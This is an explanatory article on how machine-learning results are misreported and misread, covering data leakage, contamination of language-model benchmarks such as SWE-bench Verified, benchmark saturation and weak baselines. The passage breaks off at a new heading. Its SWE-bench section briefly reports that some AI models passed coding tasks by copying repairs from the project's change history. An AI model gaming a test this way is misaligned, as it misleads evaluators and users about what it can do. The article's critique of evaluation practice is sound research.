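# Misreporting and misreading of machine-learning results, and evaluations that do not match real use

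## What lies between a test score and a claim

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program, called a model, learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Researchers judge models mainly by their scores on tests. From these scores, researchers and the companies, journalists and regulators who read their work draw broader conclusions, such as that a new method beats the old ones, that a system diagnoses as well as a doctor, or that its designers know why it works. Authors misreport a result when they claim more or less than their evidence supports. Readers misread it when they draw a conclusion that a careful author did not. Both can happen even when the score is correct.

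### From examples to a score

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags patients who probably have a certain illness. It has the records of 10,000 past patients, with age, temperature, blood values and whether each patient turned out to have the illness. The developers pick 2,000 records at random and set them aside as the test set. The other 8,000 are the training data. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its outputs closer to the recorded diagnoses. The developers run the model on the test set only after training is over.

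Researchers hold the test records back because a model that only stored the 8,000 training records would get every one of them right and still be useless for a new patient. Early researchers often had so few samples that they built and tested a classifier on the same ones. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes a 1973 warning against this mistake, "testing on the training data".

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test patients are ill. The model flags 250 patients, of whom 150 are ill and 100 are healthy, and misses the other 50 ill patients. The developers score the model with a metric, a rule that converts its outputs into a number, and the same results can give different scores depending on the metric. Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is 1,850 out of 2,000, or 92.5%. Two other metrics are the share of ill patients it flags, which is 75%, and the share of its flags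 that are correct, which is 60%.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which applies the theory of psychological testing to machine learning, write the error on a test set of n cases as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information about patient i, f(xᵢ) is the model's output, yᵢ is the recorded truth, and ℓ is the penalty for any mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for each false alarm or missed patient and 0 otherwise, the sum is 150 and the error is 0.075.

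Whether that is good depends on the baseline, the existing method that developers compare a new one with. A program that flagged nobody would score 90%, since nine patients in ten are healthy. If the hospital's current checklist scores 91.5%, the model classifies 20 more of the 2,000 patients correctly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks and a metric that a research community has adopted to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of the scores, and researchers call the method at the top the state of the art. One early leaderboard was for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a model has to identify. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept the leaderboard on a personal website. According to *Datasets*, the error rates listed in February 1999 ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a neural network. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%,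 and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

### Five steps from the number to the claim

Suppose the hospital's developers now announce that their model diagnoses the illness better than current practice, is ready for the wards, and works by recognising signs of inflammation in the blood. They need five inferences to get from the test score of 92.5% to that announcement, and each has its own assumptions.

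The score has to be a fair estimate of how well the model would do on more patients of the same kind. The developers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over an endless supply of patients from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify reading the test error as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. If one patient's visits end up in both the training data and the test set, the test data are no longer independent of the model. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, though the margin of error may then grow considerably.

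Next, the difference between the model and the checklist has to be real. Both were tested on the same 2,000 patients, so only the patients on whom they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 100 and the model is right about 60. A fair coin comes up heads 60 or more times in 100 throws about 3% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. If they disagree on 300 and the model is right about 160, the advantage is again 20 patients, but a fair coin does at least that well about 14% of the time. The comparison also assumes that the developers put equal effort into both. If they spent months tuning the model and used the checklist unchanged, the tuning may explain the gap.

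To use the word "diagnoses", the developers must also assume that the test measures the ability they name, a property that psychologists call construct validity. The recorded diagnoses may be wrong or incomplete, and accuracy counts a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how oddly a test can fit the ability it is meant to measure, using the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs that became the leading benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Its competition let a model make five guesses per picture and counted the answer as correct if the official label was among them. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would count as correct. A list with two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would count as an error, even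 if the photograph showed a dog sitting on a street.

To claim that the model is ready for the wards, one must also assume that the result carries over to deployment, where the model is used on real cases and its output has consequences. Suppose a general practice adopts the model, and only 1% of its patients have the illness, compared with 10% at the hospital. Even if the model catches ill patients and raises false alarms at the same rates as before, 10,000 patients will produce 75 correct flags and about 550 false ones. The share of flags that are correct drops from 60% to 12%, while accuracy rises to about 94%. A decision to use the model also assumes that its flags lead to something useful, that it serves different groups of patients fairly, and that it does no wider harm.

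The remark about inflammation is a claim that the model works the way its developers describe, and the score is almost no help in checking it. Two models with the same 92.5% could rely on different patterns, one on blood values and the other on traces of which doctor ordered the test. Developers need other experiments to tell them apart, such as an ablation, in which they remove part of the method or a kind of input and measure how much the score falls.

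Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the path somewhat differently. They treat the comparison with a rival as part of the estimation, leave out the model's inner workings, and add an inference about whether anyone could predict the outcome better. But they too compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, borrowing the image from the testing theorist Michael Kane. If one inference fails, the conclusion can fail even when the others are sound. In that case, they advise narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it. For example, the hospital's developers could still truthfully say that their model made fewer errors than the checklist on 2,000 of the hospital's past patients.

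### Fraud, error, overclaiming and misreading

A claim can go wrong at any of these steps for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A developer who invents test results commits fraud. One who fails to notice that the same patients are in both the training and test sets makes an error, and the published score is unintentionally false. In overclaiming, the score is correct but the conclusion drawn from it is stronger or broader than the evidence supports, while misreading happens after publication.

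Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give as an example of overclaiming a 2017 paper that reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The classifier had achieved a low error on test images drawn from the same source as its training images. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that dermatologists do a different job, since they work in a wide variety of circumstances and have to cope with unpredictable changes. As an example of misreading, they cite a 2015 paper that reported better-than-human results on ImageNet. That paper was more careful than most to limit its claim to the task, but popular articles still described image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collected similar headlines about language, such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". These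 headlines were based on results from particular benchmarks, but researchers give benchmarks names, such as "reading comprehension", that encourage this misreading.

Little of what follows concerns fraud, which critics inside the field have mostly declined to allege. In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, John McCarthy (1984), then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, considered the charge that colleagues were trying to fool funding agencies and the public. He answered that there was no reason to think them less motivated than other scientists to do good work. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to the faults they describe and illustrate several from their own papers. This doesn't measure how common fraud is, but it does show that honest researchers can produce every other kind of failure.

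### Fifty years of self-criticism

These complaints predate current technology. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked programmers who gave code names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believed it did what the names implied. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". In 1984 McCarthy criticised papers that reported only that a computer had done something new. Often the program had solved a single sample problem, and readers could suspect that its author had tuned it to that problem. In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe wrote that AI researchers rarely published performance evaluations. Lipton and Steinhardt recount that Cohen and Howe urged researchers to settle on sensible measures of progress and to ask why a method works and when it will not. Cohen (1991), in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 150 papers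 from the conference and found two ways of working, each incomplete for designing and analysing AI systems.

By 2018, the field had plenty of numbers, and the criticism had shifted. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that year to papers that reported strong scores but left unclear what had produced them, or described them in inflated language. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) goes further and argues against judging work by marginal gains on a leaderboard. Such criticism is growing quickly. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) gathered about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks, and more than half dated from 2023 or later.

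### Why the field relies on benchmarks all the same

Benchmarks were introduced as a remedy for exaggeration. In the mid-1980s many funding agencies had grown wary of AI because it so often delivered less than was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, proposed stricter evaluation in response. He had the government's standards institute, NIST, prepare shared collections of recorded speech, and graded research groups on how well their systems recognised it. *Datasets* quotes Kenneth Church, a specialist in language technology, as saying that this made the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Funders could see whether the error rate was falling. The researchers at first objected to two tests a year but were soon testing themselves every hour. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark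 Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods.

If each group gathered its own test set, differences between the sets would hide the differences between the methods. Sharing one test set avoids this and takes little effort. In many sciences, researchers check a finding by collecting fresh data with the published procedure. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried this with ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, a loss that *Datasets* equates with some five years of progress in the field. The order of the models barely changed, however, which is why Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, regards rankings, not scores, as the main thing benchmarks provide.

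Benchmarks have also settled arguments. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a $1 million contest to predict its customers' film ratings, and 5,169 teams took part. The contest showed the value of matrix factorization. Researchers had proposed this technique for film recommendation as early as 1998, but it was not apparent that it beat the usual approach until the leaderboard compared the two. ImageNet did the same for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, when such a network beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points in 2012. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning had carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change minds.

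Benchmarks may not reliably identify the better method. Hardt concedes that their success is an observation made in hindsight, and in at least one case they failed to separate two methods that later benchmarks did. On the digit benchmarks of the 1990s, support vector machines were competitive with neural networks. *Datasets* lists this among the reasons why interest in neural networks dwindled for years, until newer benchmarks clearly showed that they were superior.

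Scores now matter well outside research. Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Official guidance on testing is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published with a draft guide in 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, issued a best-practice document on automated evaluations that explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. Most of the effort so far has gone into making the score a fair estimate. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have never seen.

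## Tests whose answers reach the model beforehand

NIST withholds its new test data from developers because a model can score well on questions whose answers have already reached it. Researchers call this leakage. It occurs when information that would not be available in real use gets into the training or selection of a model and inflates its test score. Developers are often unaware of it because it usually comes from an ordinary mistake in preparing the data.

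### How answers leak

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts the leakage found in published research into eight types. Any of them could happen to the hospital developers with their 10,000 patient records.

The most basic mistake is to have no test set. More often, developers split the records into training and test sets, but only after working on all of them. Suppose some blood values are missing, and the developers fill each gap with an estimate calculated from all 10,000 patients. The estimated values for test patients then follow patterns from the training patients, which makes the test easier than real use. The same happens if the developers duplicate the records of ill patients because there are few of them, and split the data afterwards, since copies of one patient's record can end up in both sets.

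Choosing the model's inputs, or features, can leak answers too. If the developers keep the blood markers that best match the diagnoses in all 10,000 records, they have used the test patients' diagnoses to build the model. Duplicate records can also leak answers if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test set.

Even when training and test data are properly separated, a feature can be a proxy for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A doctor seeing a new patient would either lack that information or not need the prediction. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether a feature is legitimate, so Kapoor and Narayanan don't offer a general rule and ask researchers to justify their features.

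The remaining types of leakage concern a test set that differs from the cases the claim is about. A model meant to predict the future must not be trained on records later than those in its test set. A model meant for new patients must not be tested on patients from its training data, but one study put different tissue images from the same patient in both sets. The test cases must also be representative. In a study of autism diagnosis, researchers left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so made the task look easier than it is. Earlier writers did not count such biased sampling as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because it also produces a misleading pattern in the data and an inflated score.

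### A tiny error on pure noise

Choosing features too early can make a model look nearly perfect when there is nothing to learn. The standard demonstration comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. It uses cross-validation, a way of testing models when data are scarce. Researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test part once, then average the ten errors.

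Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe a simulation with 200 people and 1,000 genes. A coin flip decides whether each person has cancer, and the gene measurements are random numbers. No method can predict a coin flip, so the true error is about 50%. The simulation first selects the 20 genes that best match the cancer labels across all 200 people, then runs 10-fold cross-validation on those genes. The notes report an error of 3%.

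Among 1,000 random genes, about 20 will differ between the two groups by more than 2.3 standard errors by chance, and the researchers keep these genes. Because the chance differences were found across all 200 people, they tend to hold in the tenth set aside for testing, but they would disappear in new people. When the researchers repeat the selection in every round, using only the nine training parts, the estimated error returns to nearly 50%.

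The 3% is probably too low for a simulation of this size. Choosing 20 genes that match the outcome by chance in 200 people should bring the reported error down to roughly 20%. The textbook's 3% comes from a more extreme case, in which the researchers keep the best 100 of 5,000 random predictors, using 50 samples. The true error is 50% in both cases.

Researchers have made the same mistake in real studies. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes work by Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) on gene data with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. The cross-validated error was close to zero, but on samples kept out of the whole procedure it was 15% to 20% higher. In one case, the error was still zero after the researchers scrambled the labels.

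The textbook makes an exception for steps that ignore the labels, such as keeping the predictors that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) questions whether even these steps are safe.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan examined whether published conclusions still hold after the leakage is removed. They chose civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. An earlier draft, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), describes how they narrowed 124 papers down to 15 that predicted civil war and used a separate test set. For the 12 papers with complete published code and data, they checked the text and code for errors and reran the analysis wherever they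 found one.

They found leakage in four papers, the same four that claimed complex models were superior. After the corrections, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, by Wang, their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.015 (0.01 in the 2023 article).

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. Take one case where war broke out and one where it did not, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the war the higher risk, with ties counting as half:

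AUC = P(score of a war case > score of a peace case)

A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. An advantage of 0.14 means that the complex model ranks 14 more pairs of cases correctly out of every 100. After the correction, the advantage falls to one or two pairs per 100. Civil wars are too rare for accuracy to be a useful metric.

Three of the four errors had the same origin. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values at all, so the model was tested almost entirely on estimates shaped by the training data. Muchlinski and colleagues revised their code in response to critiques from two other teams, but the error remained. Wang, one of the critics, and another team, Colaresi and Mahmood, then reused a filled-in dataset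 that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, so they seemed to confirm the result independently.

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, used every variable in an existing dataset as a feature, including several that were records of civil wars from other datasets. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed these variables, none of the models beat a baseline that predicted the same outcome as the year before.

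The comparison did not favour logistic regression, since political scientists had designed those models to explain past wars, not to predict new ones. However, the re-analysis covers only one small field. To compare results on the same wars, Kapoor and Narayanan also kept the shuffled cross-validation that two of the papers had used, which can let a model learn from later years. The re-analysis shows only that these four papers had not demonstrated that complex models predict civil wars better, and such models might still do so. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code, which they could not do for the three papers that had not shared everything.

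### How common leakage is

In their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan also collected 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Together, these reviews identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

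In *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis that Narayanan advised, Jerdee (2025) used language models to narrow 5 million papers to about 1,000. Jerdee reports doubling the number of papers known to be affected by data leakage and finding signs of thousands more.

These numbers do not measure the share of all research that suffers from leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But the reviewers were also looking for errors in fields they had chosen, and the error rates they found varied widely. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Most of the 30 fields are medical. In Normal Tech's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is because medical researchers check each other's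 work more carefully. The count also doesn't show how many of the papers reached a wrong conclusion, because few reviewers corrected the errors and reran the analysis.

### Model info sheets and REFORMS

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions, whenever they base a scientific claim on a model's performance. They have to argue that the test set had no contact with the training data at any stage, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the population the claim is about. Most papers that base scientific claims on machine learning include none of these arguments, though some partly address the first by reporting results on data held back from training.

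Leakage is also one of eight kinds of pitfall covered by REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* gives the example of a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. News outlets reported that the method could revolutionise the music industry, but Kapoor and Narayanan found that the result came from leakage. REFORMS also covers errors of interpretation, such as declaring a model fit for clinical use without evidence that it works in other settings. It is meant for referees and journals as well as authors.

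There is little evidence that either form reduces leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the info sheet against the four civil-war papers and found that it would have exposed every error. But they already knew the errors, and an author who does not understand leakage may fill in the sheet wrongly and falsely reassure reviewers. Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. A proper test would compare the error rates of papers written with and without the form, which Kapoor and Narayanan do not report. They point out that reporting standards have improved research in other fields, but say that checklists will not help without a change of culture.

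### When the training data is the web

Political scientists can inspect their own training data, but researchers testing a large language model often cannot inspect the data it was trained on. These models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions and their answers also circulate. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions or answers. Some benchmarks include a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of the training data. This works only if developers look for the string and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string.

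The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for passages that overlap with the test questions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. They found that models did better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of the gap may exist because tasks that resemble a lot of existing code are easier. An overlap search can miss a translated or reworded question, and outsiders can rarely run one because most companies keep their training data secret.

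Researchers who cannot see the training data can rewrite the questions instead, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem. If the model scores lower on the new versions, it has probably memorised some of the originals. But a model that learned the method from a leaked answer may solve the new version too, so the leak goes undetected. Rewriting may also accidentally make a question harder, so that even an uncontaminated model scores lower.

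Another approach is to use questions written after the model's training data was collected. LiveCodeBench, for example, gathers programming problems along with their release dates, so testers can pick those a given model cannot have seen. The model then can't copy a memorized answer to the exact question, but it may still copy the answer to an older one that closely resembles it. A model may also do worse on recent problems because they are harder, not because it had seen the older ones. The questions also stop being new once developers train later models on more recent data.

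### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination helped discredit what had become the standard test of AI programming. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of automatic tests, which the model does not see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

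Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people judging each one. In August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted the score whenever they launched a new model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10% in a review also titled *SWE-bench Verified*, and called that rate relatively low.

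By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test would run only if the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements the task did not state. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

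The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, which is above Epoch AI's estimate even if the 362 problems outside that group are all sound. If a model could solve none of the 82 except by luck or prior knowledge, it could score at most about 84% without them, and the best models had nearly reached that score.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. This suggested that the solution had been in the model's training data.

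To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

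This questioning proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but no count. A model may have learned from a fix it cannot recite, and it might have solved a task even without having seen the fix it recites. Unfair tests also make models look worse while contamination makes them look better, and nobody has published an estimate that separates the two effects. The ranking of models may also be wrong if some had seen more of the tasks than others.

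On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Automated reviewers working with a researcher had identified 200 bad tasks, and human engineers had identified 249. This time, some of the tests were too lax rather than too strict, so incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, less than five months after making it.

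Answers can also reach a model during the test. A software project usually keeps a record of every change to its code, including the repair the model is supposed to produce. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from these records. Epoch AI deletes the later records and cuts off network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. It still publishes scores on the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed".

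Even if a model had not seen the answers, passing the tests would not show that its code is good. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

### Do private tests last longer?

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the test questions private. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined whether this also keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They measured saturation, which occurs when the best models' scores are too close to distinguish the models. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation, and the private ones were no less saturated than the public ones.

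That comparison is very weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, chance alone would make either all four private ones saturated or none of them one time in eight. The study found no sign of a difference, but with so few private benchmarks it cannot show that they saturate as fast as public ones.

Saturation also differs from contamination. A benchmark can saturate because models have really mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as a good outcome. A secret test may give an accurate score and still become too easy. A contaminated test can still separate models, though partly by how much of the test they have seen.

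The count of 29 depends on how the study measures saturation. Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of the difference that chance would typically produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

The index S is close to 1 when the top models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. A benchmark counts as highly saturated if S is 0.7 or higher. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions.

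The question count used in the calculation makes a large difference. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 87%. If the benchmark is counted as having about 32 questions, its saturation index is 0.87, which is high. With all 1,000 questions, the index is 0.01, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues tried the calculation both ways and found that the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% remained in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more dependable than their statement that nearly half are saturated.

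Age and number of questions were the properties most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, although the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula. Expert-built benchmarks seemed less saturated than others of similar age.

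A private test makes it harder for answers to end up in the training data, though developers can still tune their models to it if they see their scores often enough. But outsiders cannot check the questions. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, against 68.5% for the previous model, and published nothing about what the benchmark contained or who had checked it. If SWE-bench Verified had been equally secret, only OpenAI could have found its unfair tests. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard, including those for internal benchmarks, should come with an audit trail that lists what reviewers checked and removed, any requirements the tests leave unstated, the precautions against leakage, and a separate score on the cleanest questions.

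## Weak baselines and gains credited to the wrong cause

Keeping the answers away from a model makes its score more trustworthy, but a claim that one method is better than another also depends on the other method's score. A baseline is weak when the comparison underestimates what it can do. The authors may have picked an outdated baseline, left its settings untuned, or given it less data or computing time than their own method. The new method then does better partly or wholly because of how they set up the comparison. Authors can also misread a real gain. If they changed several things at once, they may credit the improvement to the change they find most interesting when a different one produced it.

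### Improvements that did not add up

A field can report gains for years without improving on its best system if every paper starts from a low baseline. Suppose the best search engine scores 30 on a benchmark. One paper raises a simple engine's score from 22 to 25, and another raises a similar engine's score from 23 to 26. Both papers report a three-point gain, but neither beats the best engine or shows that its idea would improve that engine.

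For *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Timothy Armstrong and colleagues collected results on shared test collections from search papers published at conferences since 1998. Dozens of papers reported improvements, yet there was little evidence that search technology had improved over the decade. The papers' baselines were generally weak, and often scored below the median of the systems entered in the original evaluations years before.

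A similar result surprised language-modelling researchers in 2017. Before training a network, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as its size and how much it changes in response to each error. Gábor Melis and colleagues ran a thorough automatic search for good settings for both new designs and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, and the LSTM performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt conclude that a series of gains credited to complex new designs had come from better tuning of these settings. They suspect that the field would have learned more from the details of the tuning. They also cite a reading-comprehension benchmark on which simpler networks and linear classifiers beat earlier, more complicated models.

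### Sixty of 76 papers on fluid equations

The most detailed count of weak baselines comes from fluid mechanics. Engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity change across space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and computes the flow in small time steps. A finer grid is more accurate but slower. A neural network trained on a solver's output can approximate the answer much faster, and some papers claim speedups of up to a million times.

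Nick McGreivy, then a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton, hoped to use machine learning to solve equations in his own research. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he recalls finding that the high-profile papers had not compared their networks with the fastest solvers available. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) then reviewed the field in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They found 82 papers, published by April 2023, that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method.

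McGreivy and Hakim judged these 76 by two rules. One is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many authors compared the speed of a network with that of the much more accurate solver that had generated its training data. But a solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. On a two-dimensional grid, doubling the spacing leaves a quarter of the points and often allows time steps twice as long, which cuts the work about eightfold. Without this rule, the same solver would count as many times faster when run on a coarser grid.

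The other rule is to compare with an efficient method for the equation being solved. Choosing one takes expertise, because the best method depends on the problem. For flows with shocks, which are abrupt jumps in pressure or velocity, McGreivy and Hakim recommend methods built to handle them, but other methods are faster for smooth flows.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. Of these, 25 used an inefficient baseline, and the other 35 broke only the rule on equal accuracy. Two more papers were doubtful, and the 14 that passed tended to report smaller gains.

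These judgements required discretion, but when McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper met a rule, they counted it as meeting the rule. They also wrote to each paper's authors and received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. Seven respondents agreed with them, six disagreed and two added information. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their 76 entries as a result.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, mostly from highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. In seven of the ten, the standard method now won. Six of the results were:

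| Equation | Published result for machine learning | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, another paper | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection (transport by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| One-dimensional Burgers' equation (a simplified flow) | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
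| One-dimensional Burgers' equation, another paper | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation (used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The first row concerns the Fourier neural operator, the most cited method in the review. Its developers reported that the network took 0.005 seconds on a grid of 256 by 256 points, while a standard solver took 2.2 seconds. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with a different solver on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, each of which holds a more detailed description of the flow. The network was still seven times faster, but they ran it on a graphics processor (GPU) and the solver on a laptop, so the hardware may explain part of the remaining difference.

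A Google team independently reached a similar conclusion about the method in the second row. The team's leader, Stephan Hoyer, had co-written the paper that claimed the 80-fold speedup. He called the review "a nice summary of why I moved on" to weather and climate.

### Missing negative results

Of the 82 papers, only four reported that machine learning did worse than the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim also read 232 abstracts that described experimental results in this field. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. Some papers gave running times for only some equations, or compared with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text.

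To measure this bias, McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that researchers know to be much slower than standard solvers on such problems. Only five of these papers compared its speed with a standard solver's in the abstract, and only seven did so anywhere. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver reported the comparison in the abstract.

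That contrast is weaker than it looks, because McGreivy and Hakim included a paper among the 76 only if it compared speeds, but did not require this of the 60. Of the seven slow-method papers that did compare speeds, five put the result in the abstract, which is close to the rate among the winners. Still, it is striking that 53 of the 60 papers did not mention a known weakness. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

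They want authors to plot cost against accuracy and explain why each baseline is strong. They also want referees to reject papers for ignoring good practice, but not for reporting a method that does worse than the baselines.

### Counting the cost of training

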